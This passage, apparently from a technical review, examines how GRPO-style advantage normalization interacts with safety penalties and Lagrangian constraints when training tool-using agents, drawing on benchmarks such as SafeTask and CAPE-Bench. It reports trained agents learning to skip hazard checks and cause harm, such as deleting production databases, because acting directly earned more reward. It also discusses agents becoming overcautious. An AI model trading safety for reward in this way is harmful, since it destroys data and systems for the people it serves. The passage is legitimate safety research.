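Experiments with agents show that the cancellation can determine whether a run works. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gave agents a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. When every rollout in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the differences between scores, and the division magnified them. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with success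 rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division raised success to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% of ordinary GRPO without the bonus. The bonus was unrelated to safety, but its weight cancelled in the same way as a penalty's.

### Larger penalties on SafeTask and CAPE-Bench

Dong and colleagues tested whether a larger penalty makes agents safer on benign requests with rare hidden hazards. In one SafeTask job, a user asks the agent to tear down four databases in a test environment called "qa". In the hazardous version, "qa" points to the production cluster, which has no backups, and the agent could discover this with one extra tool call.

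The second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, consists of pairs of tasks that differ only in a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, that determines whether the requested action is a violation. Its hazards occur in 10% of episodes by design. On both benchmarks, the reward gives credit for the task and subtracts a small amount for every tool call, a further amount for calls that reveal the hidden fact, and a larger amount for harm.

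The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B for 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench, with two updates per step. The table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes in which each agent caused harm. TAP is the paper's own method. For the rows marked ×4 and ×8, the researchers multiplied every negative reward by that factor.

| Method | Qwen, SafeTask | Qwen, CAPE | OLMo, SafeTask | OLMo, CAPE | Gemma, SafeTask | Gemma, CAPE |
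|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6 | 31.2 | 84.8 | 34.4 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| Prompt asking for caution | 85.5 | 35.5 | 80.0 | 37.6 | 70.5 | 51.4 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GRPO, penalty ×4 | 98.6 | n/a | 98.0 | n/a | 99.3 | n/a |
| GRPO, penalty ×8 | 94.3 | n/a | 94.8 | n/a | 95.9 | n/a |
| Lagrangian GRPO | 99.1 | 91.4 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 96.8 | 67.6 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 27.9 | 56.9 | 25.4 |

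Training with GRPO made all three agents more harmful, and they remained more harmful than before training even when the penalty was eight times as large. Dong and colleagues report that where the larger penalty did reduce harm, the agents were not checking more often.

Plain GRPO predictably taught the agents to skip the check, because skipping it earned more reward. SafeTask includes only jobs where acting directly beats the best safe route by 0.03 to 0.30 in average reward, and CAPE-Bench sets the reward deduction for checking so that acting directly comes out 0.10 ahead. The rows with a changed penalty are therefore the informative ones.

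### Why eight times the penalty did so little

SafeTask's median settings give a rough idea of what the larger penalties should have done. A direct success takes two tool calls and scores about 0.9, a careful success takes seven and scores about 0.5, and a catastrophe scores −0.7. With hazards in 10% of episodes, the average scores are:

| Penalty | Act directly | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.50 |
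| ×4 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ×8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At ×4, acting directly is still slightly better on a typical job, so we can learn little about normalization from that run. At ×8, checking is clearly better. Dong and colleagues argue that a larger penalty can't fix the problem because the objective still compares policies by their mean reward, but on these figures checking has the higher mean reward at ×8.

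Dividing by the group's standard deviation can explain why training didn't follow the mean reward. Suppose three rollouts in a group of 32 check and the other 29 act directly, which is close to how often the untrained Qwen model avoided harm. With the penalty at ×8, a checking rollout's expected advantage is +0.23 without the division and −0.04 with it. With the division, a checking rollout gets −3.11 in the few groups without a violation, which outweighs its small average gain in the other groups.

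This explanation is plausible but uncertain. At SafeTask's average hazard rate of 12.4%, the expected advantage with the division is about +0.09, which slightly favours checking. Forty training steps may also have been too few for agents that rarely checked at the start. The paper doesn't include a run with the eightfold penalty and no division, which would have settled the question.

### What the Lagrangian baseline shows

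Dong and colleagues present Lagrangian GRPO as representative of constrained reinforcement learning, and it did little better than GRPO on SafeTask. But they don't report the limit they set on the harm rate, the multiplier's step size or final value, or whether they combined reward and cost before or after normalizing.

The baseline follows *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), which expresses limits as violation rates, makes the weights on reward and costs add up to 1, and normalizes each term before combining them. If Dong and colleagues combined the terms before normalizing them, a rising multiplier would have cancelled out just like a fixed penalty.

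The limit matters as much, because an agent that always acts directly on SafeTask causes harm in only about 12% of episodes. The rest contain no hazard. If the limit was above 12%, the trained agent met it and the baseline worked as designed. If it was lower, training stopped before the multiplier had brought the agent's harm rate down to the limit.

The second case is plausible in a short run. With the median figures above, the penalty has to grow by about 2.4 before checking is worthwhile. If the harm rate stayed 0.1 above the limit and the multiplier were updated once per training step with a step size of 0.06, it would rise by only 0.24 in 40 steps.

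On CAPE-Bench, the baseline cut Gemma's harm from 98.6% under GRPO to 67.6%, with almost no change in completed tasks, and OLMo's from 86.1% to 71.5%. Qwen's harm was higher than under GRPO. Each of these numbers comes from one run. They suggest that adding a multiplier to GRPO doesn't guarantee safety, but they are weak evidence against constraints in general, because the agents either met a loose limit or had not yet been forced to meet a strict one.

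### Weighting the worst rollouts

TAP, short for tail-aware post-training, changes how rewards turn into advantages. It first computes the usual normalized score z for each rollout, then gives rollout i a weight

w_i = exp(βz_i) / Σ_j exp(βz_j), with β = −2,

and sets its advantage to 1 − G·w_i. Because β is negative, the weight grows exponentially as the score falls, and the worst rollouts get most of the negative advantage.

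The formula comes from a model of a risk-averse user. Instead of the average reward, training maximizes (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], the certain reward that the user would accept in place of a random reward r. In an example from the paper, acting directly carries a 10% chance of losing 1.5. A check that removes this risk is worth a penalty of up to 0.15 when training maximizes the average, and up to 0.53 when it uses the formula with β = −2.

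Here are TAP's advantages for the two groups of eight, with P = 1:

| Group | Rollout | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | Deleted directly, no harm | +0.42 | +0.98 |
| One violation | Checked first | +0.27 | +0.98 |
| One violation | Violation | −2.64 | −6.87 |
| No violation | Deleted directly | +0.58 | +0.96 |
| No violation | Checked first | −1.73 | −2.89 |

In the first group, TAP punishes the violation much harder and rewards checking almost exactly as much as a lucky direct deletion. But in the second group, the checked rollouts are the worst, so TAP discourages checking even more than GRPO does. The method needs violations in nearly every group.

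That may partly explain why TAP did better on CAPE-Bench than on SafeTask. Dong and colleagues raised the hazard rate to 40% for training on CAPE-Bench but left it at its natural level on SafeTask, where some groups would have contained no hazard. The benchmarks differ in other ways, though. Qwen's perfect score on CAPE-Bench covers only four task templates, all of which also appeared in training. Qwen got that score by asking permission almost every time.

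TAP reduced harm below the untrained model's level in all six comparisons, and its agents still finished most tasks. Completion in hazard-free episodes stayed within about five points of GRPO except for OLMo on CAPE-Bench, where it fell from 84.6% to 74.6%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, where a customer may withdraw a request at the last moment, TAP cut Qwen's harm from 51.2% before training to 3.1%, while GRPO raised it to 55.2%. These are the paper's best safety results, but an agent that causes harm in 66.5% of SafeTask's hazardous episodes still causes harm in about 8% of all episodes.

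Normalizing the scores before weighting them keeps the weighting from fading as the agent's rollouts become more alike. With raw rewards, the weighting's strength depends on β times the group's standard deviation. Without normalization, harm on SafeTask rose to 71.9% for Qwen, 90.8% for OLMo and 99.6% for Gemma. But normalization also makes the effect of a larger penalty saturate under TAP, just as it does under GRPO. The trainer controls caution through β, but the method doesn't link a value of β to a particular harm rate, as a limit on the tail would.

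Caution can also lower average returns. In a small test with real investment returns, GRPO learned to choose the stock market, which returned 12.2% a year on average, while TAP chose Treasury bills 99.8% of the time and earned 3.3%. The lower return is worth accepting if the losses avoided are bad enough, as they often will be for an agent that might wipe a production database.

### Dropping the division

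A simpler remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. In the group with one violation, the violating rollout's advantage is −1.725 at P = 1 and −7.85 at P = 8, so a larger penalty still has a larger effect. In the group without a violation, the checked rollouts' advantage is only −0.075.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation or normalize by response length. Lamb and colleagues trained all their budget-aware agents with Dr. GRPO, so differences in penalty size carried through to the updates.

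There is a theoretical reason to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation when outcomes depend on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, rewarding each prediction according to how the event turned out. Without the division, the expected advantage in a group of G samples is (G − 1)/G times the true one, so only its overall size is slightly off. The division scales advantages differently for each outcome. As a model grows confident, its predictions' scores vary more after a surprising outcome than after an expected one, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the penalty for being wrong.

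Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO in a simulation with known probabilities. It pushed predictions to the highest or lowest value available, and its average calibration error was 0.239. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the error was 0.002. On real gene experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The task involved no tools or harm, but the failure has the same cause as skipping the check, since a rare bad result gets too little weight.

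The division does have benefits. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that it acts as a separate step size for each prompt, with larger steps where rewards vary little and the objective is smoother. On mathematics questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better when trained with the division than without it, but they found no clear difference at 7 billion parameters. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics scored higher with Dr. GRPO than with the standard method, by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

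*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In a test with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs. A trainer who scores harm with a learned cost model therefore has more reason to remove it than one who uses a program to check the disk for harm.

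These results suggest that the division is modestly convenient on mathematics but a disadvantage when training relies on a rare penalty for its safety signal. Without the division, though, the scale of the rewards matters again. At P = 100, one violation in a group of eight gets an advantage of −88 and can dominate the batch, so training may need a smaller learning rate or a cap on advantages.

A compromise is to keep the division but set a minimum for the standard deviation. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) sets this floor in proportion to the average size of the returns. With a floor of 10%, the checked rollouts in the harmless group would get −0.77 instead of −1.73, while the group with a violation would be unchanged. The method also subtracts a further penalty from violators after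 the normalization, so the division can't cancel it. In a simulated hybrid vehicle that had to finish its trip with the right battery charge, the full method met the requirement in 75.4% of runs on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the floor contributed.

### Making hazards more common in training

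Groups with no violations do less damage when they are rarer. If every rollout acts directly, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no violation when hazards occur 10% of the time, and a 1.7% chance when they occur 40% of the time.

On CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, Dong and colleagues trained with 40% hazardous episodes. They weighted each hazardous episode by 0.25 and each safe one by 1.5, which restores the original 10% rate in the objective and in each group's mean and standard deviation. Oversampling with these weights makes the harm signal steadier but no larger. GRPO still ended with harm rates of 86% or more on CAPE-Bench because acting directly still had the higher average reward.

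Without the weights, harm would count for more, and the agent would learn to act as if hazards were four times as common as they are. It might then check or refuse too often. The trainer would also have to convert the measured violation rate before comparing it with the limit. If all the harm comes from hazardous episodes, a rate of 8% in training corresponds to 2% in normal use.

The extra hazards have to appear among rollouts of the same request, so that the group contains some direct actions that hit a hazard and some that don't. Adding separate, obviously dangerous prompts doesn't change the groups for ordinary requests. *Multi-Task GRPO* notes that tasks differ in how often their prompts produce zero advantages, which distorts each task's real share of the update. If every rollout of a dangerous prompt scores the same, its advantages are all zero, and extra copies of it would add nothing.

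### Picking a first penalty

A trainer can estimate a reasonable penalty from a few hundred episodes before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting model several times on each request, with hazards as common as they will be in use. Record the violation rate, the typical score of a harmless run that took the quick route, and the typical score of a careful run.
2. Subtract the careful score from the quick one and divide by the violation rate. The result is roughly how far a harmful run must score below a harmless quick one before care pays. If the careful route also does some harm, divide by the difference between the two routes' violation rates instead.
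3. Double the result, since the violation rate is uncertain. A true rate of 10% measured on 300 episodes could easily come out anywhere from 7% to 13%. If the sample contains only a handful of violations, collect more episodes first.
4. Compare the penalty with the value of the task. It must exceed the full task reward if an unsafe success should always score below a safe failure. It must also stay below the point where refusing beats being careful, which was 90 in the disk-space example.
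5. Compute the advantages for the recorded groups, once with this penalty and once with a penalty four times as large, and add up the advantages of the careful runs. If the sum is negative both times, raising the penalty further is unlikely to help. Drop the division, use larger groups or make hazards more common, then compute the sum again.
6. Train for a few dozen updates and measure the violation rate again. If it has fallen but is still above the limit, double the penalty. If it hasn't moved, repeat the fifth step with fresh rollouts, because the agent may have stopped trying the careful route.

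In SafeTask's median figures, the careful route earns 0.4 less reward than a direct success, and a model that nearly always acts directly causes harm about 10% of the time. A catastrophe must therefore score at least 4.0 below a direct success. The original reward puts it 1.6 below, the fourfold penalty 3.7 below and the eightfold penalty 6.5 below. Doubling 4.0 as a safety margin gives a gap of 8, or a score of about −7 for a catastrophe. With the division in place, the fifth step would still be necessary to check whether a penalty of that size affects the update.

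## Normalizing reward and cost separately

If the trainer subtracts the weighted cost from the reward before group normalization, the normalization can cancel an increase in an adaptive multiplier, just as it cancels a larger fixed penalty. Several papers therefore normalize the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

### Two orders of operation

Let rollout i have reward R_i and costs C_k,i, with weight λ_R on the reward and λ_k on cost k. To combine first, the trainer computes one score per rollout,

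S_i = λ_R R_i − Σ_k λ_k C_k,i,

and normalizes it, so that A_i = (S_i − mean) / σ_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the scores in the group.

To normalize first, the trainer computes a standardized reward Z_R,i = (R_i − mean) / σ_R and a standardized cost Z_k,i for each k in the same way. The advantage is then

A_i = λ_R Z_R,i − Σ_k λ_k Z_k,i.

The first version can be rewritten in terms of the same standardized quantities. The distance of R_i from its mean is σ_R Z_R,i, and the distance of C_k,i from its mean is σ_k Z_k,i, so combining first gives

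A_i = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R,i − Σ_k (λ_k σ_k / σ_S) Z_k,i.

The trainer chose λ_k, but the weight applied to the standardized cost is λ_k σ_k / σ_S. For equal multipliers, a cost that varies more within the group gets more weight. Since σ_S depends on every multiplier, changing one of them changes the weight of every term.

Within a single group, σ_S divides all the terms equally, so the update changes in length but keeps the direction of the ordinary Lagrangian gradient estimated from that group. The balance between reward and costs shifts only when the algorithm adds up many groups, each divided by its own σ_S.

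### A group of eight, both ways

Here is the disk-space group from the discussion of penalties, with the harm recorded as a cost of 1 instead of a lower reward. The weight on cost is λ, and the weight on reward is 1 − λ.

| Rollout | Reward | Cost | Combined first, λ = 0.5 | Combined first, λ = 0.8 | Normalized first, λ = 0.5 | Normalized first, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted directly, no harm (five) | 1.0 | 0 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +0.48 | +0.42 |
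| Checked first (two) | 0.9 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.32 | −0.68 | −0.04 |
| Deleted directly, violation (one) | 1.0 | 1 | −2.62 | −2.64 | −1.03 | −2.00 |

The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.043 and the costs one of 0.331. If the trainer combines them before normalizing, the effective weights on reward and cost are 0.13 and 1.02 at λ = 0.5, and 0.03 and 1.01 at λ = 0.8. Raising the cost multiplier λ therefore leaves the cost's weight almost unchanged and cuts the reward's weight by about three quarters. If the trainer normalizes them separately before combining, the same increase in λ roughly doubles the violator's advantage, as one would expect.

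In this group, normalizing first looks worse for safety because it stretches the small reward difference of 0.1 to the same scale as the harm, which discourages checking. But most of the problems described earlier came from groups with no violation, where normalizing first helps. Suppose six rollouts delete directly without harm and two check. Combining first gives the two that check an advantage of −1.73 for any value of the multiplier λ. Normalizing first gives them −0.87 at λ = 0.5 and −0.35 at λ = 0.8, because the reward's weight falls as λ rises.

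Normalizing reward and cost separately can change the outcome of training, as it can for the agent that deletes directly in 75% of its rollouts and does harm in a tenth of those. When the trainer combined the two before normalizing, the average update discouraged checking even with an infinite penalty. If it normalizes them first, the checked rollouts' advantages in a group of eight add up on average to −3.04(1 − λ) + 0.36λ, which is positive once λ exceeds about 0.89. An adaptive multiplier can therefore teach this agent to check if training lasts long enough for λ to pass that value.

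### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues built their method, Constrained GRPO, on normalizing first. The costs are yes/no indicators for whole trajectories, and the multipliers come from unrestricted numbers z, one for each term:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + Σ_j exp(z_j)),

where j runs over the costs, and the reward gets what is left, λ_R = 1 − Σ_k λ_k. This is a softmax, which Roy and colleagues had already used for their game character. It lets one constraint take over nearly the whole update if necessary without making the update larger.

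Their main theorem describes how the update g from one group responds to a change in z_k when the trainer combines first:

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k (∂g/∂λ_k − Σ_j λ_j ∂g/∂λ_j), with

∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k / σ_S + g · Cov(S, C_k) / σ_S².

In the first line, j runs over the reward as well as the costs. N_k is the direction in parameter space that would increase cost k, so the term −N_k / σ_S is the intended effect. The covariance term rescales the whole existing update, including the parts that come from the reward and the other costs. (The sum over j is always zero, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the normalized advantages unchanged.)

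For the other order, the corresponding result simplifies to

∂g/∂z_k = −λ_k (N_k / σ_k + g).

The other terms still shrink when λ_k rises, because the weights must add up to 1. But with separate normalization, they shrink by a proportion that depends only on the multipliers. If rewards and costs are combined before normalizing, that proportion also depends on how they vary within each group.

### Lava and a battery

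The first of three experiments uses a 10-by-10 grid in which a small neural network must reach a random goal. A fifth of the tiles are lava. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at every step, and the agent can recharge it by standing still. The two costs are stepping on lava and letting the battery fall below 10%, each with a limit of 1%.

Across 512,000 training episodes and five random seeds, learning was more consistent when reward and cost were normalized before being combined. The agent's violation rates rose towards their limits, which let it reach the goal more often. Combining reward and cost before normalizing drove both violation rates close to zero early and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. This made the agent too cautious, though a trainer worried about irreversible harm might prefer that.

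In a test with fixed weights, the multiplier had little control when the trainer combined reward and cost before normalizing. A lava weight of just 0.01 was enough to bring visits to lava near their minimum. When the trainer normalized first, visits fell gradually as the weight increased. The effective-weight formula suggests why combining first had this effect. If all rollouts in a group reach the goal and differ only in whether they touched lava, the lava cost has an effective weight of 1 however small λ is.

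### Driving

In the second experiment, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters learned to plan a car's path for the next four seconds. After supervised training on driving data, reinforcement learning used about 11,000 scenes from the benchmark NAVSIM-v2, with 16 rollouts per scene. The reward covered progress and comfort, among other things. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases.

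The benchmark's overall score multiplies a weighted average of driving quality by several pass/fail terms, so one serious violation sets a scene's score to zero. Stage 1 of the test uses 450 real scenes, and Stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position and has to correct itself.

| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Stage 1: on drivable area | Stage 1: progress |
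|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the overall score (hard gate) | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, combined first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, normalized first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
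| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Normalizing reward and cost before combining them worked better than combining them first, with both fixed and adaptive weights. But switching from fixed to adaptive weights made a larger difference than changing the order, at least on Stage 1.

PPO-Lagrangian, which pairs PPO with an adaptive multiplier and a critic, scored highest on Stage 2. It also avoided collisions more often in both stages (98.6% against 95.7% of Stage 1 scenes), but it made slower progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter network. No method reached 99% on the drivable-area constraint in these difficult test scenes. The results table includes no measure of spread across repeated runs, so the 0.02 gap between the top two methods on Stage 2 may not be meaningful.

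When the trainer combined reward and cost before normalizing, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1, but the car still left the road too often and its progress kept increasing. The harmless disk-space group shows how this can happen. If all 16 plans for a scene obey the constraints, or all break them in the same way, only the reward varies, and normalization scales it back to full strength no matter how small its weight is. Compliance improved within about 1,000 steps when the trainer normalized reward and cost separately before combining them. Collisions later became more common, and the collision multiplier rose in response.

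Training with the hard gate made the model worse than it had been after supervised training. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gate removing all learning signal whenever the model breaks a rule. That may be only part of the reason, since the starting model already stayed within the drivable area in nearly four out of five test scenes. A similar gate did nearly as well as the best rule when Lamb and colleagues trained agents to stay within budgets, so this result isn't conclusive evidence against hard gates.

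### School mathematics

The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The required share of correct answers was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. GDPO in the table also normalizes first, but without adaptive multipliers.

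| Method | 1.5B: correct (tokens) | 3B: correct (tokens) | 7B: correct (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

Normalizing reward and cost before combining them gave more correct answers than combining them first at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian answered four more questions per thousand correctly than Constrained GRPO, but its answers were longer. GDPO's low accuracy at that size is weaker evidence for Constrained GRPO, because GDPO has no threshold for correctness and kept shortening its answers even as accuracy fell.

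All the models met their thresholds on the training questions, but on the test questions even the best results fell short of the required accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Girgis and colleagues set lower thresholds for smaller models because an unreachable threshold can stall training. With softmax weights, a constraint that the model can never meet keeps gaining weight, while the weights on the reward and the other constraints shrink toward zero.

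### Other methods that normalize first

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately, but without constraints or adaptive multipliers. The paper proves that if the trainer sums uncorrelated rewards before normalizing, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first reward. Normalizing them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

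In an experiment on translation into Japanese, one reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. In one example, a model trained with GRPO got a near-perfect readability score by writing entirely in English. Across the test set, GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to those of the untrained Llama model only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. Similarly, a safety cost could have little influence on training if it varies much less than the task reward.

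In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward within its group, add the results and then normalize the sum across the batch. They tested this by training models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to make correct function calls in the right format. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. The gains over GRPO were smaller for the larger model.

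Their results also count against the simpler remedy of dropping the division. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but produced no correctly formatted outputs in the test. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without rescaling the format signal was probably too weak.

Normalizing reward and cost separately doesn't make their weights easy to choose. On mathematics questions, Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on a length limit from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from the AIME competition, this raised accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

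*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the constrained version to robot arms. The policy trains inside a learned video model, where one network predicts success and another predicts the risk of hitting an obstacle. The advantage is the normalized reward minus η times the normalized cost, where η is adaptive and can take any non-negative value. In simulation, the arm finished its task without touching an obstacle in 53.25% of trials, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. With obstacles in new positions, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% for SafeDojo and 49.50% for SafeVLA.

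None of *SafeDojo*'s ablations compares the two orders of normalization. In a test on one task, holding η fixed lowered safe success from 48% to 46%, a difference of one trial in fifty. The starting value of η mattered far more. Safe success was 58% when η started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and η moves by 0.005 per update if the predicted cost is 0.1 above its limit.

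### What λ means after the division

Constrained GRPO does not solve the original Lagrangian problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. In that problem, the price λ is the same for every request. When the trainer normalizes first, the price in a given group is

(λ / λ_R) · (σ_R / σ_C).

With equal weights, the effective penalty for a violation in the disk-space group is 0.043 / 0.331, or 0.13. On another request with one violation in eight, where half the rollouts fail at the task and score 0, the penalty is 0.5 / 0.331, or about 1.5. The penalty for destroying a file is over ten times larger on the second request, only because the agent is less reliable at the task. The multiplier can still bring the average violation rate to its limit, but the agent will be too careful on some requests and too careless on others, so it will earn less reward than it could for the same amount of harm.

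Separate normalization can also rank the same outcomes differently in different groups. Suppose success has a reward of 1 and harm has a cost of 1, with equal weights. If the trainer combines reward and cost before normalizing, a safe failure and an unsafe success both score 0 and get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows formally that separate normalization can distinguish such cases, and presents this as an improvement. The table shows how it distinguishes them in two groups of eight, each with four safe successes.

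| Rest of the group | Advantage of a safe failure | Advantage of an unsafe success |
|---|---|---|
| Three safe failures, one unsafe success | −0.46 | −0.94 |
| One safe failure, three unsafe successes | −0.94 | −0.46 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger penalty. On a request where the agent often does harm and rarely fails, training discourages an honest failure twice as strongly as a harmful success. A higher λ would correct this, but the trainer can't tell from λ alone which outcome training discourages more.

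Even when the cost measures severity, if only one rollout in a group violates the constraint, its standardized cost is the same whether the harm was mild or severe, because the group's standard deviation grows in proportion to that rollout's cost. A single penalty saturates for the same reason.

*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, identifies a related problem with yes/no scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages in every mixed group add up to G, so a group in which one rollout differs from the rest influences the update as much as one that is evenly split. TRiMS instead subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a trainer did this for both reward and cost, the trade-off between them would be the same for every group in the batch, and a severe violation would count for more than a mild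 one. GDPO also normalizes across the batch, but it doesn't achieve this because it first divides by each group's standard deviation.

Using a batch-wide standard deviation doesn't help when all the rollouts in a group have the same cost, because the cost term is then zero. This becomes the usual case as the agent improves. At a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no violation. When every rollout in a group violates the constraint, the reward alone determines the update, as it does with an additive penalty.

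Rownak and colleagues apply their penalty after normalization and don't subtract its mean, so it still has an effect in a group like that. The penalty grows with the size of the violation, up to a cap. It can discourage what the agent did, but if no rollout was safe, it can't indicate what the agent should have done instead.

### Results from language agents

None of the gridworld, driving and mathematics experiments, nor the tests of MO-GRPO, GDPO or *SafeDojo*, involve a tool-using language agent that could do harm. Dong and colleagues did train such agents with their Lagrangian baseline, but they don't report which order they used, so their results can't settle the question. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, reports four attempts to normalize several rewards separately for a search agent, none of which beat a single reward gated on correctness. The runs were small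 and didn't measure harm, but they are a reason not to assume that GDPO's gains on function calling carry over to longer tasks.

The closest test is *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act as a general practitioner for simulated patients. The model can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Treating a patient who needed a referral and making an unnecessary referral both count as safety costs, and tests have a separate cost.

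| Model | Correct diagnoses | Needed referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Constrained GRPO did better than GRPO on all three measures, but the difference in missed referrals was only three patients out of the 201 in the test set who needed one. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, which may have stopped it from rising far enough. They call the remaining failure rate far from clinically acceptable. They also didn't train a constrained agent that combined reward and cost before normalizing, so their comparison doesn't show whether the order matters.

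## Updating the multiplier when measured costs are noisy

An adaptive multiplier can swing back and forth even when the trainer measures costs exactly, because the policy takes time to respond to it. Rare violations and faulty detectors worsen the swings. Most experiments on these problems use simulated robots and cars. Two of the studies below trained language models, one to limit answer length and the other to limit harmful text, but none trained an agent whose tool calls could do damage.

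### Why the multiplier overshoots

The basic update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the average cost measured on the latest batch, d is the limit and η is a step size. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses and shortfalls. It therefore keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, and peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. It comes down only once the agent has spent some time below the limit.

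Suppose the disk-space agent has a limit of 0.05 and λ must cross 1.11 for the agent to switch between deleting directly and checking first. The two routes tie at that value, and the agent switches 20 updates after λ crosses it. With η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.025 per update while the agent deletes directly and falls by 0.02 while it checks. λ passes 1.11 after 45 updates and reaches 1.63 before the agent changes its behaviour. It then swings between about 0.7 and 1.6, completing a cycle every 83 updates. The harm rate averages 5%, as required, but it alternates between 10% when the agent deletes directly and 1% when it checks.

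In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe this cycle, in which the policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small and becomes too cautious once the multiplier has grown large. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the standard convergence theory avoids the problem by assuming that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. In the disk example, cutting η to 0.05 narrows the swings in λ to between 1.07 and 1.16, but λ then needs 444 updates to reach 1.11, whereas Dong and colleagues trained their SafeTask agents for only 40 steps.

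### Adding proportional and derivative terms

In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed updating the multiplier by proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the engineering method behind many thermostats and cruise controls. In the form that Spoor and colleagues give,

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · D),

where the three K's are constants that the trainer chooses.

- The proportional term uses e = Ĉ − d, the current excess. It vanishes as soon as the cost reaches the limit and turns negative below it.
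- The integral term uses I, the running sum of past excesses, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. With the other two constants at zero, this term alone is the basic update, with K_I as the step size.
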